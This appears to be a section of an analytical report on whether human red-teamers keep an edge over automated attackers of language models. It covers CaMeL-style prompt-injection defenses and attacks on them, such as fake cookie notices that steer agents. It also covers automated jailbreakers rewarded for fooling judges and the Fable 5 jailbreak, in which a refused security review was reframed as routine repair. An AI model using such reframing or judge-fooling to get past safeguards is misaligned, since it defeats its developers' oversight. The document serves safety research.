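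Open-ended requests cause a different problem for CaMeL. It has to write its plan before reading the to-do list that determines which steps the plan needs. AgentDojo hardly tests this, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built *AgentDyn*, a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require such changes. Each task also depends on at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. CaMeL and other defenses that depend on an initial plan became much less useful on these tasks.

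Agents that operate a computer through its screen have the same difficulty, since they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a plan in advance with many branches for what might happen, such as a cookie notice appearing. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. This version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

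Foerster and colleagues also found a way to attack it. An advertisement can imitate a cookie notice so that the agent clicks on it and opens the attacker's website. The agent is still following its approved plan, but false information has made it take the wrong branch. Attackers who can't give a CaMeL agent new instructions may therefore still be able to deceive it. Defenses against this are less certain because they again depend on a model detecting the deception.

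Determined attackers have also tested this design less than its strong results might suggest. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested such defenses mostly against fixed attacks, as they did with the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues later attacked. Narisetty's team ran their own small adaptive test on Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions. Progent cut the standard attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack the team adapted to Progent by hand did no better, at 2.6%. But the agent ran on a small, weak model, and the team tried only one kind of adapted attack.

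Designers may also weaken the protection themselves. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that a guarantee based on tracking information holds only where the system tracks it, and that designers often relax the rules to keep an agent useful. An attacker would then look for the exceptions.

CaMeL does not protect against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, because it treats the user's request as trustworthy and everything else as suspect.

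## Is the human advantage temporary?

By late 2026, automated attackers had beaten human red-teamers in several tests, though people still used some strategies that the programs missed and still decided what to test. The human lead in finding attacks that a computer can score is probably temporary, and in some areas it has already disappeared. People will probably keep their lead longer in choosing what to look for and judging how much a failure matters, but this is partly a guess, because nobody has held a contest in those skills.

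### A goal that Anthropic met early

On February 19, 2026, Anthropic wrote that by January 1, 2027, it would have a jailbreak-finding method that "matches or exceeds the current collective abilities of all of our bug bounty participants." The company had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It believed its technical approach should work, but warned that research progress can be hard to predict.

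Anthropic met the goal on October 6, after 229 of the 316 days it had allowed itself, so the people closest to the work had either underestimated its speed or left themselves a generous margin. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports the early finish but cautions that the results don't show that AI is better than safety experts overall, because they cover one set of challenges and safeguards.

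The test differed a little from the goal. The goal referred to "current" abilities, meaning those of February, but Anthropic compared Anvil with bounties that ran from April to September. Participants may have had more experience and better tools by then, which made the test harder. But the test covered only the biological weapons classifiers, while the goal also included the chemical ones.

One early finish is also weak evidence about Anthropic's forecasts in general. In May 2026, the company postponed a phase of an unrelated security project by four and a half months because it wanted the resources elsewhere. The October update of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) still lists bug bounties among the protections the company plans to maintain or improve, so Anthropic apparently hadn't decided that Anvil could replace people entirely.

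### Lessons from two older fields

Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that human red-teamers "remain the most effective source" of tailored attacks. They also complained that the field lacked effective automated attacks, so their remark describes the tools of the time and doesn't rule out better ones.

Simple algorithms attack image classifiers far better than people do, but this doesn't show how long a human lead lasts, because people never led there. Researchers considered it infeasible for a person to make the necessary alterations by hand, while the algorithms were reliable early on and needed little compute. By contrast, GPT-Red, which did well against language models in 2026, was complex and needed a lot of compute.

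In image research, too, the best way to attack most defenses was for a person to write code and run it, according to Nasr and colleagues. The algorithm found the alteration to the image, but a person had to adapt the algorithm to the defense. Coding agents have begun to do this adapting for attacks on language models, although the agents in *Claudini* relied heavily on earlier human methods.

People seem to have the advantage in computer security, where new attacks have come mainly from human ingenuity. Nasr and colleagues name two exceptions, password cracking and fuzzing. Fuzzing software feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to find ones that crash it. In both cases, each attempt takes almost no effort and success is easy to recognize. How closely jailbreaking and prompt injection resemble these exceptions probably matters more than whether they resemble computer security as a whole.

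The security precedent has also weakened since 2025. That year, Anthropic described an AI system that lagged behind the best human teams at the toughest challenges. By June 2026, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than "all but the most skilled human security experts," according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A US official said one of the company's Mythos models had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, said the model had broken into almost all of them within hours.

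Finding software flaws differs from jailbreaking a model, but people thought both depended on human ingenuity. In software security, only a small group of top specialists still seems to outperform automated systems. Most comparisons of human and automated jailbreaking used open competitions or bounties, so they provide little evidence about a comparable group of top jailbreakers.

### When a computer keeps score

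Reinforcement learning needs an automatic score, and software can score many attacks. If an injection is meant to make an email assistant decline Friday's meetings, for example, software can check the calendar. OpenAI could train GPT-Red on such results for as long as it was willing to pay for the computing. We should expect trained attackers to keep improving wherever their success can be checked reliably.

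Many jailbreaks have no such check, so a model has to judge whether the answer was harmful and useful. Judging gets harder as defenses improve. Suppose a judge recognizes every real success but also accepts 2% of failures. The table shows what this judge would report after 10,000 attempts. All figures are invented.

| Attempts that really succeed | Real successes | False successes | Share of reported successes that are real |
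|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 85% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 5% |

Against the strongest defense, an attacker trained on the judge's verdicts is rewarded about 20 times for fooling the judge for every real jailbreak, so it will probably get better at fooling the judge. People who can tell a dangerous answer from a convincing but useless one would then have a lasting advantage.

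Having an AI model grade each answer several times doesn't correct the model's consistent mistakes. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) had an AI agent repair the safety behavior of a small model whose refusals had been removed. The agent could test its work on 338 questions, and the researchers held back another 337 for a final check. A second AI model graded each answer three times, and the researchers averaged the grades. Averaging reduces random errors, and the held-back questions reveal whether the agent has merely fitted its work to the practice set. Neither would reveal a consistent mistake by the grader, because the same model graded both sets.

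However, checking the judge's verdicts takes far less work than finding the attacks. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 210 reported successes in the last row of the table would finish in 17.5 hours. The program would still have found all ten real jailbreaks. Its developers would need a few people with the expertise to check the verdicts, but those people wouldn't have to be good at jailbreaking.

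Anthropic also gave government red-teamers direct access to its classifiers' scores and found that this helped them refine their attacks. The same access might help outside testers close part of the gap with Anvil, but probably not for long, since a program can act on thousands of scores in the time a person takes to think about one.

### A thousand copies of one attacker

A company can run many copies of an automated attacker at once, which it can't do with its best human red-teamer. This advantage is limited because copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas, while a crowd of people produces more varied ones.

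Suppose a defense has a weakness that takes an unusual idea to find. There is an 80% chance that the idea is simply beyond a given model, in which case no copy will ever find it. Otherwise, each copy has a 5% chance. A single copy then succeeds 1% of the time overall. If a hundred people also have a 1% chance each, but independently of one another, the two groups do very differently:

| Attackers | Chance that at least one finds the weakness |
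|---|---|
| One copy, or one person | 1% |
| 100 copies of the same model | 20% |
| 10,000 copies of the same model | 20% |
| 100 different people | 63% |
| 100 copies each of five different models | 67% |

More copies of the same model add almost nothing after the first hundred, but different models help a lot if their blind spots are independent. The figures in this example are also invented, and real models probably share many blind spots because their developers train them on similar text. Shared blind spots would explain why Anvil, which did better than people on most measures, still missed a third of the strategies in Anthropic's sample.

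New models may remove some of these blind spots, since an automated attacker such as Anvil improves whenever its developer gives it a better model. Human attackers' own skill doesn't improve that way, but both they and defenders can use the new models too.

Automated defense could hurt human attackers more than automated ones. The agent in Skye and Eam's experiment worked for 12 hours. If developers could repair a commercial model that quickly, a person who needed a week to learn its weaknesses would face a different defense every day. This is speculation, since the experiment used only one small model, but the possibility weakens the hope that people will keep up by adapting to each new defense.

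### Limits on attempts

Commercial services may allow an attacker only a limited number of tries. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a strategy of making universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce and shutting down attacks that succeed. The company keeps customer data on Fable for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, even though this hurts its relations with customers.

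Such limits would favor people only if people needed fewer attempts than programs, which isn't always true, since Anvil made few requests in the hidden-reasoning test. The limits also can't preserve a human lead in a company's internal testing, where the developer can run its own automated attacker without them.

### The jailbreak that led to export controls

Human researchers found the jailbreak with the largest political consequences in 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of them. Two days after the release, Amazon called administration officials to share its report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

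On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios's sources said the jailbreak gave access to parts of Mythos that threaten national security, but the safeguards the researchers got around were Fable 5's.

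In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, founder Katie Moussouris describes Amazon's report, which Anthropic showed her privately. The researchers gave several Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. It complied when they presented the job as routine repair work, and they then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris calls this a multistep, manual process and mentions no automated attacker.

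The results were narrow. Fable 5 identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. CyberScoop reported that other specialists also saw no evidence that anyone had reached the dangerous new capabilities that worried officials.

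Presidential adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the controls took effect (James, 2026, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). Government officials feared that the models' cyber capabilities would reach people who shouldn't have them. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had actually produced, but officials seem to have been thinking about what else it could produce.

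Moussouris argued that nobody could fix the behavior without making the model worse at defending software. Anthropic later trained a classifier that blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne where security researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

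The episode doesn't show that people can find attacks that programs can't. Presenting a forbidden task as a harmless one is an old idea, and an automated attacker would probably have tried it, though nobody reported giving one the same task. We also can't tell how long the researchers needed, because Amazon was one of Anthropic's security partners and may have had access to Fable 5 before the release.

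The Fable 5 case does show what people may contribute besides searching for jailbreaks. Before the launch, government teams, outside companies and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. Amazon's researchers drew attention to a minor behavior at the edge of what the classifiers should block, and the consequences were far greater than its technical severity would suggest. An automated attacker instructed to ignore such behavior would not have reported it.

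### Deciding what counts as a failure

After the dispute, Anthropic proposed a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it is working on with Amazon and other partners. It has five levels, from informational to critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four things:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist.
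- Breadth: how many different harmful tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the finding is only informational, whatever its other scores. The Amazon jailbreak would probably be rated informational, because much weaker models could produce the same results.

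A jailbreak's rating can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would not matter today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Programs can do some of this grading. Anthropic measured capability gain in the Amazon case by giving the same tasks to other models, and an automated system could do that routinely. It could also test a technique on many tasks to see how broadly it works. Estimating how easily a criminal could obtain a technique takes more knowledge of the world, though a model may eventually do that well too.

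Better grading would not have settled the disagreement between Anthropic and the government, because they disagreed about how much risk to accept. People will have to make that decision for as long as they want to control what AI systems may do. But making it doesn't give them an advantage at attacking, since a person can decide that the email assistant must never reveal salaries without being any good at getting it to reveal them.

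The decision also affects who should do the testing. A company's staff may overlook a problem because they have already classified it as harmless, and they may build the same assumption into an automated attacker. Outsiders can bring a different view. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies with unusually deep access. These evaluators could use automated attackers of their own, and their independence would make them valuable even if none of them could outperform an automated attacker.

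### Experts who work with agents

A second dispute in June shows how hard it has become to separate human attacks from automated ones. Shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker known for jailbreaking AI models claimed to have jailbroken it, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a true jailbreak because it hadn't got past the separate classifiers. The hacker used several AI agents together, according to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, so even if the attack had got past them, it would be unclear whether to credit people or automation.

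The same problem affects most of the evidence. People and programs divided the work differently in each case:

| Case | Who chose the goal | Who supplied the method | What wrote or produced the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prompt-injection competition | The organizers | Participants | Mostly participants |
| Scripts on Crucible | Dreadnode | Users | Users' scripts |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | Researchers | Researchers | A program |
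| *Claudini* | Researchers | A coding agent, building on published methods | The agent's programs |
| Anvil | Anthropic's researchers | Claude, with some strategies from researchers | Claude |

Programs have taken over the writing of attempts and then part of the invention of methods. In every case, people still chose the goal.

Some of the same people also contributed to the evidence on both sides. Chawin Sitawarin was a main contributor to the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, which found people ahead of automated search. A year later, 智东西 lists him among the first three names on Anthropic's article on Anvil. The human attackers Anvil beats are competing against a system built by people who also know how to attack models.

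Computer security has never sharply distinguished human attackers from automated ones, because it assumes the attacker is a person using a computer. Nasr and colleagues explain that a system traditionally counts as robust if the strongest human attackers can't reliably break it, even with large amounts of computing power.

This suggests a better question than whether a program can beat an expert who works alone. We can ask how much an expert adds to a program:

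human contribution = success of expert and program together − success of program alone

Suppose an expert alone breaks 50 of 100 scenarios, a program alone breaks 80, and the two together break 90. The program is better than the expert, but the expert still adds ten scenarios. If a later program breaks 95 alone and 96 with the expert's help, the expert adds only one, which may no longer justify the expert's fee.

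The expert's contribution could even become negative if the expert interrupts promising searches or insists on poor ideas. None of the main comparisons measured this contribution, but it may still have been positive in 2026 because people used strategies that Anvil missed.

On this view, the best programs may already be better than people at many kinds of attack, but a company can still benefit from hiring people because they have ideas that programs lack. How long that benefit lasts depends on how quickly programs learn those ideas.

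### Dated expectations

In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. Models that could do all the work of a top AI research team could presumably also invent new kinds of attack, as UK AISI's specialists did with Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

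"Plausible" doesn't give a probability, though, and the forecast would also come true if AI only made human researchers much faster, in which case people might still supply the main ideas. The forecast doesn't mention red-teaming specifically, so it gives no date by which Anthropic expects programs to surpass the best specialists at every kind of attack.

Other predictions suggest that people or programs will still need to look for attacks. Anthropic said in June that universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 would probably turn up eventually, and that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant. Jessica Ji, the Georgetown analyst, expects human expertise to remain very important, but she gave no date either.

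Luta Security's Moussouris predicted in June that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. If she is right, outsiders could soon build an attacker like Anvil on an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.
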